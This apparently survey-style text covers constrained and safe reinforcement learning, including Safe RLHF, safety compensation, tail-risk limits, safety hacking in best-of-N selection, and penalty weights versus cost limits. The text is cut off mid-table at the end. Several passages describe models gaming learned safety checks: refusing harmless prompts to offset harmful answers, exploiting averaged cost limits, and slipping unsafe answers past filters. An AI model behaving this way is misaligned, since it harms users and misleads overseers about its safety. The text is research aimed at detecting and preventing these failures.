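This procedure could find exploits the designer has not thought of. In the cleaning gridworld, an agent in training might learn to push dirt under the cupboard, which takes fewer steps than walking to the bin. If the expert always walked to the bin anyway, the network would learn to forbid pushing dirt under the cupboard.

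Anwar and colleagues tested this with a track on which an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile. The designer wants the agent to go round the track clockwise, but an ordinary agent earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile. An agent given constraints learned from an expert that drove clockwise round the track performed as well as the expert. The method also worked for two simulated running robots, whose hidden rule was not to go more than three units backwards. A modified version of a standard imitation method did equally well in these tests, while a simple classifier trained to tell the expert from an ordinary agent did much worse.

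The methods differed more when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to the same robot with two disabled legs, and to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task. Only the constraints from the new method let these agents perform at the expert's level. The constraints from the other two methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the agents earned less reward than agents trained without constraints, even though a violation ended the episode. This supports Ray and colleagues' suggestion that constraints should carry over between tasks, at least when the learned constraints forbid no more than necessary.

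The method's probability formula holds only in deterministic worlds. The method can learn only absolute prohibitions based on the current state and action, so it could not learn a rule that allows two touches per episode. It also needs a simulator to train agents, so an exploit that exists only in the real house never appears in the comparison, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to forbid it. The method misses any harm that leaves no trace in the state, because that harm does not appear in the comparison either.

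The demonstrations can mislead. If an expert never uses a useful shortcut because they don't know about it, the network may learn to forbid it. If the expert brushes against a vase once, the network treats the contact as permitted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) goes beyond absolute prohibitions by learning both a cost function and its limit from people's preferences. Whether a constraint is learned from demonstrations or preferences, an agent can find behaviour that satisfies the learned version but violates the real one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls this safety hacking.

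## Averaged cost limits and learned safety models

Even if the cost signal records every harm correctly, the standard limit applies only to the expected cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. With L = 2, the household robot may touch fragile things in four steps of one episode as long as it touches nothing in the next. Language models allow more offsetting because designers often train them with costs that can be negative. A very cautious answer can then lower the average enough to permit a harmful one.

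### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought cost limits to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF usually fits a single reward model to those judgements, but Safe RLHF fits two models. Crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness ranking, and a cost model C learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels, so that C should score unsafe answers above 0 and safe ones below 0.

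The original goal was strict: maximise the expected reward, subject to C ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give to any prompt. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they relaxed it to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The averages are taken over all prompts and answers. The designer can raise d to make harmful answers rarer, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training.

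Dai and colleagues still got good results with the relaxed version. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds of training, the share of its answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The improvement can't all be credited to the limit, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that made it misbehave, and added them to the training data.

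### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give a two-prompt example of what the relaxed limit permits. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

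Training can also reward the model for producing such a pair. Suppose it starts with two safe answers, with costs of −3 and −1. The second prompt asks for something harmful, and complying would raise that answer's helpfulness by 4 and its cost to 5. The average cost would then be 1, which is over the limit. But if the model also refuses the first prompt out of excessive caution, though the prompt is harmless, that answer's cost falls to −10 and its helpfulness falls by 1. The average cost is then −2.5, and total helpfulness is 3 higher than at the start. The model therefore does best by refusing the harmless request to offset the cost of complying with the harmful one.

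Safety compensation resembles offsetting, since in both cases something good makes up for something bad in a sum. But an agent that offsets brings its surroundings closer to the baseline, as the robot does when it puts the saved vase back on the belt. In safety compensation, a cautious answer lowers the average cost without helping whoever suffers from the harmful one. The designer therefore has to change how the costs are added up.

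Peng and colleagues do this by replacing C with the rectified cost max(C, 0). The answer with a cost of −10 now counts as 0 and the other still counts as 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. An average of rectified costs can be zero only if the model never gives an unsafe answer, so requiring E[max(C, 0)] = 0 restores the strict goal. In each batch, their algorithm trains the model to maximize helpfulness alone on safe answers, and helpfulness minus a multiple of the cost on unsafe ones. That multiple grows while unsafe answers occur, up to a cap, and never falls.

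Taking the maximum after averaging, rather than before, lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, penalize max(E[C] − d, 0), where d is now the cost threshold. With Peng's two answers and d = 0, this is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the unsafe answer goes unpenalized. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation, and argue that a limit on every sample would make training brittle. Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which limits the offsetting because even an extremely cautious answer cannot have a negative cost. With d = 0.1, nine answers with a cost of 0 are needed to offset one with a cost of 1.

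Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the limit on expected cost did not make the model safer, while training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared the two approaches on models that started above the limit.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
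|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified cost | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rectified cost | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below the limit, yet the cost model classified nearly a quarter of its answers as unsafe. With the rectified cost, average helpfulness rose slightly for both models, by 1.01 and 0.16 points, whereas with Safe RLHF it fell by 0.71 and 1.20 points.

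The table does not isolate the effect of cancelling. The models trained with the rectified cost also have lower average costs, and their penalty never decreases, so they may be safer partly because they were penalized more overall. The experiment that began below the limit is better evidence, since the expected limit was already met there. The GPT-4 figures are also much lower than the cost model's. The two judges were given mostly different prompts, which may explain some of the gap, but the cost model had also supplied the training signal.

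### Rare disasters

A limit on average cost can permit a rare disaster even when no cost is negative. Suppose one household robot touches fragile things in exactly two steps of every episode. Another touches nothing fragile in 99 of 100 episodes, but in the other it falls into a china cabinet and touches fragile things for 200 steps before it gets out. Both have an expected cost of 2 per episode, so both meet the limit L = 2.

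A designer who cares about the cabinet can limit the tail of the cost distribution instead. Value-at-risk at level ε is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most ε. Limiting it to L means that at most a fraction ε of episodes may cost more than L. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states the corresponding limit as

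CVaR_ε(C) ≤ L

With ε = 0.02, the measures compare the two robots as follows.

| Measure | Two touches in every episode | 200 touches in one episode out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | 2 |
| Value-at-risk | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR | 2 | 100 |

Value-at-risk makes the second robot look better than the first because its disaster happens in only 1 per cent of episodes, and the measure excludes anything rarer than 2 per cent. CVaR averages the disaster with one harmless episode and gives 100. So a designer who chooses value-at-risk must set ε below the frequency of the worst event they want to prevent.

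A strict ε makes training harder. With ε = 0.02, only two episodes in every hundred contribute to an estimate of CVaR, so the estimate is noisy. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed L if μ ≤ L and

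(1/ε − 1) · σ² ≤ (L − μ)²

The second robot has μ = 2 and σ ≈ 19.9, so with ε = 0.02 it satisfies this condition only if L is at least 141. The condition is stricter than a limit on CVaR, which is stricter than a limit on value-at-risk.

Tangri and Calliess tested the Cantelli method on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each and a requirement that at most 2 per cent of episodes exceed the cost limit. In the second half of training, its average violation rates on the three tasks were 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 per cent, and 100, 87 and 87 per cent of its runs met the requirement. For a method that limits CVaR, the violation rates were 3.8, 1.5 and 2.0 per cent, and 0, 87 and 53 per cent of runs met the requirement. In a task where a robot has to reach targets without entering hazardous areas, both methods scored far lower than an unconstrained agent. The Cantelli method scored 4.0 points,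 the CVaR method 6.4 and the unconstrained agent 69.0.

They also checked the common shortcut of assuming that costs follow a bell curve. Given the means and standard deviations they measured, this assumption would have understated the frequency of violations by a factor of about two million in one task and 30,000 in another.

None of these measures can detect a disaster that is missing from the sample. The robot that falls into the cabinet has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 episodes without an accident. The estimated mean, standard deviation and CVaR of its cost would then all be zero. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) also notes that average measures do not determine how cost is spread across episodes, and examines when training can control the tail without reducing task reward.

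Similar limits exist for language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximizes the average score of the worst fraction of answers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They require first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model's cost must be no more likely than the reference model's to exceed any given threshold. The robot that falls into the cabinet would fail this test against the steadier robot, because its cost sometimes exceeds 2. But the guarantee is relative to the reference model, so if that model gives dangerous answers 5 per cent of the time, the new one may do so as well.

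### Confidence about an average

A designer who measures cost on a sample of prompts also faces the risk that the sample was lucky. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this by keeping some prompts out of training. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then run the trained model on the m held-out prompts and calculate an upper bound on its true expected cost:

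average cost + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs in this sample, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the confidence level the designer chooses. If the bound is above 0, the procedure returns no model, and the designer can fall back on the old one. At a 90 per cent confidence level, the procedure returns a model that breaks the limit in at most 10 per cent of runs.

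The guarantee covers only the average cost, so it does not rule out safety compensation. Suppose half of the answers to 1,000 held-out prompts have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is about 7.5, so the upper bound at 90 per cent confidence is about −2.2. The model passes, and its average cost is almost certainly negative, but half of its answers are unsafe.

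Chittepu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times with a small model, and none of the resulting models broke the limit. If the procedure had a 10 per cent failure rate, the chance of this would be only about 4 per cent, so the result supports the guarantee. But all 30 models passed the held-out test, so the trials did not show the test rejecting a model that broke the limit. In a single trial with a larger model and five increasingly strict limits, the high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which people trying to get round the safeguards will not do.

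### Cancelling between rounds of training

Costs can also cancel over the course of training. This matters for an agent that learns in the real world, because the harm it does along the way is real. Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy the agent uses in round k. One common measure of its record adds up the rounds first and then takes the positive part:

soft violation = max(Σ (Cₖ − L), 0)

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. The stricter alternative takes the positive part in each round before adding:

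strong violation = Σ max(Cₖ − L, 0)

Suppose the limit L is 2 and the expected cost alternates between 4 and 0 for 1,000 rounds. The soft violation is 0 because the rounds below the limit cancel the rounds above it. The strong violation is 1,000 because the agent exceeded the limit by 2 in 500 rounds. Such swings can occur when a Lagrange multiplier rises and falls during training.

The cancelling also affects the finished policy. Pandit and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees for multiplier methods hold only on average over the rounds, and nobody can average the policies of a large language model. The designer deploys a single version, which in the example might have a cost of 4.

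*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves a bound that does not allow this cancelling. The algorithm trains against a limit slightly tighter than the real one, and the margin between the two shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6) by episode t. With high probability, the total strong violation then stays nearly constant however long training lasts. But the algorithm learns slowly. The bound on the total shortfall in reward grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode shrinks as T^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as many episodes.

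Even the strong version compares the limit with each round's expected cost. The robot that falls into the cabinet once in 100 episodes has an expected cost of 2 in every round, so its strong violation is zero.

### Safety hacking

Applying the limit to each answer stops safe answers from making up for unsafe ones, but the designer still relies on a learned model to judge which answers are safe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. When a user asked about getting sensitive information out of government databases, one answer was a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". The cost model rated this refusal unsafe. It might also rate a harmful answer safe if the answer avoids such words.

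They blame part of this on training the cost model with rankings. A prompt with ten answers has ten safety labels but 45 pairwise comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless answer may then get an unsafe score only because the other answers were even more harmless.

Errors like these might seem tolerable if they are rare. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* how a later selection step can make them common. They study a procedure that improves a language model's answers without training it further:

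1. Draw N answers to the prompt.
2. Discard every answer whose learned safety score is below a threshold.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward, or nothing if none remains.

Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. It happens here in two stages. In the first, contamination, the filter lets some unsafe answers through. In the second, amplification, selecting by reward favours those answers over the safe ones. An example from Dai and colleagues shows why a reward model might do this. A user asks how to become a serial killer, and a full answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness.

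To see how strong the amplification can be, let a be the probability that a single random answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above some value t. Let u be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe survivor does, the procedure must return an unsafe answer. Therefore

P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − u)ᴺ

Suppose no safe answer scores above t, so a = 0, and u = 0.01. The right-hand side becomes 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 0.63 for N = 100 and 0.99 for N = 500. If the designer draws 500 samples to find a better answer, a filter that lets through one unsafe answer that scores above t per hundred samples fails almost every time.

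Safe answers need not have a strict ceiling for this to happen. The general condition is that, as N grows, we can keep raising t so that

N · a(t) → 0 and N · u(t) → ∞

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe survivors with a reward above t. When the condition holds, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1. The outcome depends on which group supplies the extreme scores, so the filter's average accuracy is not enough to predict it. If the filter wrongly admits one answer in a thousand and the reward model scores those answers even slightly above the rest, 3,000 samples are enough to return one of them 95 per cent of the time.

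Wachi and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 39 per cent of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out for the unsafe answers as for the safe ones. Safety hacking rose from 2.3 per cent of returned answers with one sample to 99.96 per cent with 8,192, even though the unsafe answers were actually less useful. When the errors had the same spread in both groups, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 samples, so drawing more samples is not dangerous in itself.

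The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and ranked those that passed with Safe RLHF's reward model. They used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, to determine which answers were actually unsafe. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe and splits the figure for 256 samples by cause.

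| Reward model | One sample | 256 samples | No safe survivor | Unsafe survivor outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With one sample, the reward model has no alternatives to rank, so 9.1 per cent is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. With 256 samples, a safe answer was nearly always available, and the unsafe share increased because Safe RLHF's reward model scored unsafe answers higher. When a different reward model, Skywork, ranked the same filtered answers, more samples made the result safer. This comparison is the most convincing part of the experiment, because only the ranking changed. With Safe RLHF's reward model and a different filter, ShieldGemma, the unsafe share rose only from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent.

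The judge is itself a learned classifier, so its errors also affect the exact percentages. All the prompts were harmful requests, and ordinary use should produce fewer unsafe answers. Still, the designer would not have seen the problem in the learned reward, which kept rising with N while a separate GPT-5 mini rating that took safety into account got worse.

A designer could penalize cost instead of using a hard filter. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choose the answer with the highest R − λC, after setting λ on a small set of prompts so that the expected cost meets a limit. A suspicious answer then loses some of its score, whereas a hard filter treats all answers that pass it equally. But the limit is again an average over prompts, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others (safety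 compensation). And if the cost model mistakes a harmful answer for a very safe one, subtracting its negative cost raises its score and makes it more likely to be chosen.

### Staying close to the reference distribution

Amplification happens because the selection concentrates on a few extreme answers, so a designer can limit it by restricting that concentration. The reference distribution here is what we get by drawing answers from the original model and keeping those that pass the filter, without looking at their rewards. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers in it. For a selection procedure that returns answer y with probability π(y), where the reference probability is π₀(y), define

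K = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y)

K is 1 if the procedure simply copies the reference distribution, and it grows as the procedure favours some answers over others. Wachi and colleagues prove that

P(safety hacking) ≤ κ + √((K − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

This bound does not depend directly on the number of samples, so it protects any procedure that keeps K fixed, however many samples it draws. Best-of-N selection can increase K without limit as N grows, so the bound does not guarantee protection at large N.

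They tested such a procedure, which caps the learned rewards and then picks an answer at random, giving answers with higher rewards a higher probability. In the simulation, κ was 0.025 and K was at most 5, so the bound allowed about 34 per cent of returned answers to be unsafe. The measured unsafe share stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent for every number of samples. With a weaker restriction on concentration, it reached 15 per cent at 8,192 samples.

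Restricting concentration cannot remove contamination. At K = 1 the bound is exactly κ, because a procedure that copies the reference distribution also copies its unsafe answers. The procedure cannot identify these answers because the filter has already classified them as safe, so lowering κ requires a better filter.

Staying close to the reference can make answers less safe. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, the restricted procedure returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for plain best-of-N selection. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, and the restriction also weakened that useful effect. The theory also assumes that the N answers are independent, so it doesn't cover an agent that revises its answer step by step to raise the learned scores. Wachi and colleagues think such an agent may amplify the filter's errors more strongly.

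## Choosing between a penalty and a cost limit, and setting its strength

A designer can penalise each unit of harm or cap the total. Replacing a penalty with a limit on the same measure usually leads to behaviour that a different penalty weight would also have produced, so it seldom prevents offsetting, interference or cost gaming. The vase on the conveyor belt is a partial exception.

### Occupancy measures

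The two forms are easiest to compare if we describe a policy by how often it does each thing. A policy's occupancy measure gives, for every state s and action a, the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, with later times discounted:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t. For the household robot, one entry x(s, a) might be how often it steps forward while facing the vase. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use occupancy measures because they turn the expected return into a weighted sum, Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a). The expected cost is likewise Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a). Dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s.

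Not every set of numbers describes a possible policy, because the robot cannot act in the kitchen more often than it arrives there. For every state s, the numbers must satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ x(u, b) · P(s | u, b)

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and the last sum adds up the arrivals from every earlier state u and action b. All of these conditions are linear, and so is the cost limit. A CMDP is therefore a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum under linear conditions:

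maximize Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to the arrival equations, x(s, a) ≥ 0 and Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ L

Without a cost limit, the possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at some corner, so an agent with no cost limit never needs to randomize. A cost limit cuts through the solid and can create a new corner partway along an edge, where the policy is a mixture of the two policies at the ends of that edge. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the best policy randomizes in at most as many states as there are limits.

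### When a penalty and a limit choose the same policies

The Lagrangian adds the limit to the objective at a price λ:

Σ x(s, a) · (r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)) + λL

When λ is fixed, the term λL is the same for every policy, so the agent has an ordinary task with reward r − λc, where λ is the weight of the penalty on c.

A policy that is best under such a penalty is also best under some cost limit. Suppose the policy's expected cost is C. Any policy that earned more reward at the same cost or less would score higher under the penalty, so none exists, and the original policy is best under the limit L = C. Lindner and colleagues accordingly describe the weight of an impact penalty as the multiplier for an implied limit.

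The reverse is only partly true. For every limit that some policy can meet, linear programming guarantees a penalty weight λ* at which the best policies under the limit are also among the best under the penalty, but other policies may tie with them. Suppose the household robot has three routes and may touch fragile things in at most two steps per episode on average.

| Route | Task reward | Steps of contact | Score under the penalty |
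|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4λ |
| Middle | 7 | 2 | 7 − 2λ |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under the limit, the robot does best by tossing a coin between the short and long routes, which gives an average reward of 8 and an average of two steps of contact. Under the penalty, it always takes the short route if λ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and always takes the long route if λ is above 1, which leaves the allowance unused. At λ = 1, both routes score 6 and so does tossing a coin, so the robot has no reason to prefer the coin toss. If the designer forbids randomizing, the middle route is the best one within the limit, but no value of λ makes the robot choose it.

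A penalty is therefore sure to reproduce the limit only if the penalized task has a single best policy at λ*. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the same point and adds that randomizing is hard to defend when people want decisions they can explain. The right amount of randomizing depends on where episodes begin. In the paper's two-state example, an agent that starts in the left state three quarters of the time should stay there with probability two thirds, while one that always starts there should always stay.

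Ties between policies can also keep training from settling. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a place between them. Whatever the penalty weights, the agent either visits the middle place half the time, stays in one region forever, or scores the same under every policy. The weights rise and fall during training, and the agent switches between these policies. Its behavior averaged over time meets both requirements, although none of the policies it switches between does so alone.

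One remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training. During training, the agent learns what to do for each possible value of the multipliers. Once it is deployed, the multipliers track how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. This method provably meets the limits in the long run, with nearly the best possible reward.

### Costs that depend on the past

The linear program assumes that the cost depends only on the current state and action, but with an inaction baseline the cost also depends on the time step. In the vase task, a broken vase counts as a deviation only until the vase in the comparison world falls off the belt. The linear program can still be used if the designer adds the time step to the state and, when the environment is random, the comparison world's state too. For a 20-step episode, the time step alone makes the table of states up to 20 times as large.

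If a cost limit applies to every episode and not just to the average, the agent has to track how much of the limit is left. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes episodes that exceed the limit. Depending on the form of the penalty, this is equivalent to a limit on value-at-risk or on CVaR. An infinite penalty weight rules out every episode that exceeds the limit.

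In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs. They show that rewards that depend only on the state and action, and don't change over time, cannot express all of these goals. A designer who uses only a fixed penalty therefore gives up some behaviours that a limit can describe.

### The vase under a limit

In the constructed vase example, when moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward, a penalty with any positive weight favours putting the vase back. Suppose the designer replaces the penalty with a limit B on the total deviation in an episode. The agent earns 50 whether it leaves the vase safe, which uses 18d of the limit, or puts it back, which uses 4d.

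If B is 18d or more, the limit does not bind, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. Even a tiny cost of moving then gives it a reason to leave the vase alone. For the same result, the penalty's weight had to be at most m/7.

When the limit B is between 4d and 18d, the agent can earn the full 50 with certainty only by offsetting. If the limit applies to the average over episodes, the agent must put the vase back in at least a fraction (18d − B)/14d of them, which is half when B is 11d. If the limit applies to every episode, the agent must always put the vase back, though it may wait a while first.

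If the limit is below 4d, the agent cannot earn 50 in every episode. With an average limit of 2d, it could save the vase and put it back in half of all episodes, for an average reward of 25. It could save the vase for good in only one episode in nine, for an average reward of about 5.6. If the 2d limit applies to each episode instead, the agent never touches the vase.

So a generous limit removes the incentive to offset, while any positive penalty weight leaves it in place when moving is free. But the designer must know in advance that the finished job causes a deviation of 18d. In a 200-step episode, the same job would cause a deviation of 198d, and the same limit would require offsetting.

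The agent can also use the spare allowance to do other damage. Suppose a second vase is in its way. Walking round it takes three extra steps, breaking it adds 18d, and putting the first vase back takes two extra steps. With a limit of 18d on every episode, the agent has to spare the second vase, since breaking it would bring the total to at least 22d. With an average limit of 18d, the best policy gives up the first vase by putting it back in every episode, so that the agent can break the second in seven episodes out of nine. This uses exactly 18d per episode on average and takes about 2.7 extra steps instead of 3.

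The starting-state baseline causes similar trouble. When the diner in Sushi eats, the change counts against the agent's allowance, so the agent can let the meal happen only if B covers it. In a busy house, residents might use up any reasonable allowance within an hour, and after that no policy could meet the limit without interfering. A limit doesn't help with cost gaming either, because a harm that the cost signal misses adds nothing to the total, whether that total is penalized or limited.

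### The omelette argument

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because hard constraints are too inflexible for a general rule against side effects. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, however large the reward, because the eggs can't be unbroken. With a penalty of the right weight, the agent will break eggs to make the omelette but avoid breaking a vase. They accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

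A designer could answer this by allowing just enough deviation for the eggs. But on a day when the robot only has to carry a box, it does not need that allowance for cooking. The limit then does not bind, so nothing discourages further deviation within it, and the robot may break the vase to save two steps. A penalty would lower the robot's score for breaking the vase on both days. This is a better reason to prefer a penalty than the omelette example, because it also applies to limits above zero.

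Supporters of constrained learning reply that it is harder to choose an exchange rate, which a penalty weight sets, than an outcome, such as OpenAI's acceptable collision rate. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. They argue that a limit has the same units as the thing it restricts, while a weight has no meaning by itself and rarely carries over to another task. They add that limits help with accountability, because anyone can see that raising a limit weakens a requirement, whereas lowering a weight looks like routine tuning.

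Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements and allow that penalties may suit soft preferences and proxies with no clear threshold. By that rule, constrained reinforcement learning is right to use a limit for collisions, since people can say how many are acceptable, and work on impact penalties is right to use a penalty for relative reachability. Hardly anyone could say how much relative reachability a household should be willing to lose, so a limit on it would be as arbitrary as a penalty weight.

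### Finding a fixed weight

Krakovna and colleagues used a hidden score in their grid search over β, but a designer who had such a score for a real house could train the robot on it directly. Lindner and colleagues say that in practice, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does what they want.

Lowering the penalty weight until the agent does its task can lead a designer to choose a bad weight. In the vase example with free movement, the first weight low enough for the agent to collect its 50 points also makes it put the vase back, and a designer who checks only for the task reward would stop there. Lindner and colleagues also warn that the range of useful weights can be so narrow that lowering the weight in fixed steps skips it, and the agent goes from idle to unsafe in one step.

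Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows how abruptly an agent's behavior can change with the penalty weight. It describes sweeps over penalty weights in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds full of growing and dying patterns that the agent can disturb. When the task was to remove certain patterns, the exact weight made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to near zero only in that range. No intermediate weight gave both safety and good performance. When the task was to create patterns, every trained agent had a worse combined score than an agent that did nothing.

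Ramirez and colleagues compared tuning a penalty's weight with tuning a limit's learning rate, the step size by which training adjusts the multiplier. A classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values for each method, and 15 of the learning rates but none of the weights came within a percentage point of the target. The classifier trained with a limit was 84 per cent accurate at the target, compared with 74 per cent for the weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight. The task was far simpler than training an agent, whose behaviour determines the data it sees.

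*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. It caps the multiplier at the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75 per cent of the return without a penalty. The cap was 1 in a simple navigation world, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated point robot, so even a rough guess does not carry over between environments. When the agent is in use, the multiplier varies between zero and the cap according to the cost. The cap guards against the agent giving up its task, but the agent will exceed the cost limit if enforcing it requires a multiplier above the cap.

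### Letting training set the price

Most constrained methods update the multiplier after every round of training:

new λ = max(λ + η · (C − L), 0)

Here C is the measured cost and η is the learning rate. Suppose that L = 25, η = 0.01 and the cost stays at 35 for ten rounds, so that λ rises by 1. When the cost falls to 25, λ stops rising but is still at its peak, so the agent continues to become more cautious. If the cost then falls to 15, λ takes another ten rounds to return to its earlier value. By then the agent may have given up much of its task reward, and the low λ leads it to exceed the limit again.

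Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this update as what engineers call integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. They added a term for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing, so that the multiplier reacts sooner. This gives the designer more settings to choose, and *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that setting the weight on any of the three terms too high harms training. It also warns that a high starting multiplier makes early exploration safer but can hinder the task.

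Damping can also resolve the ties described above. In the three-route example, let λ = 1 and subtract a further amount proportional to (C − L)². The coin toss has an average cost equal to the limit of 2, so its score is unchanged, while always taking the short route or always the long one now scores less. This is the idea behind the augmented Lagrangian. On a small problem where no fixed weight finds the constrained optimum, Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain update does not converge, but an equivalent damped update reached the optimum at every limit they tried.

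Researchers are still working on the oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the plain and PID updates are special cases of it. Other methods use a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this can worsen the oscillation, because the network may penalize safe states that resemble nearby hazards, or lose the penalty for a hazard that the agent has stopped visiting. The paper's remedy is again an augmented Lagrangian.

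Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that applies only while the agent is over the limit. The effective price becomes

λ + αw · max(C − L, 0)

where α sets how forcefully the agent returns to the limit, and w is smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost. They tested the method on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. The table shows three of them, with the return first and the cost in brackets.

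| Task | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| Car reaching goals | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
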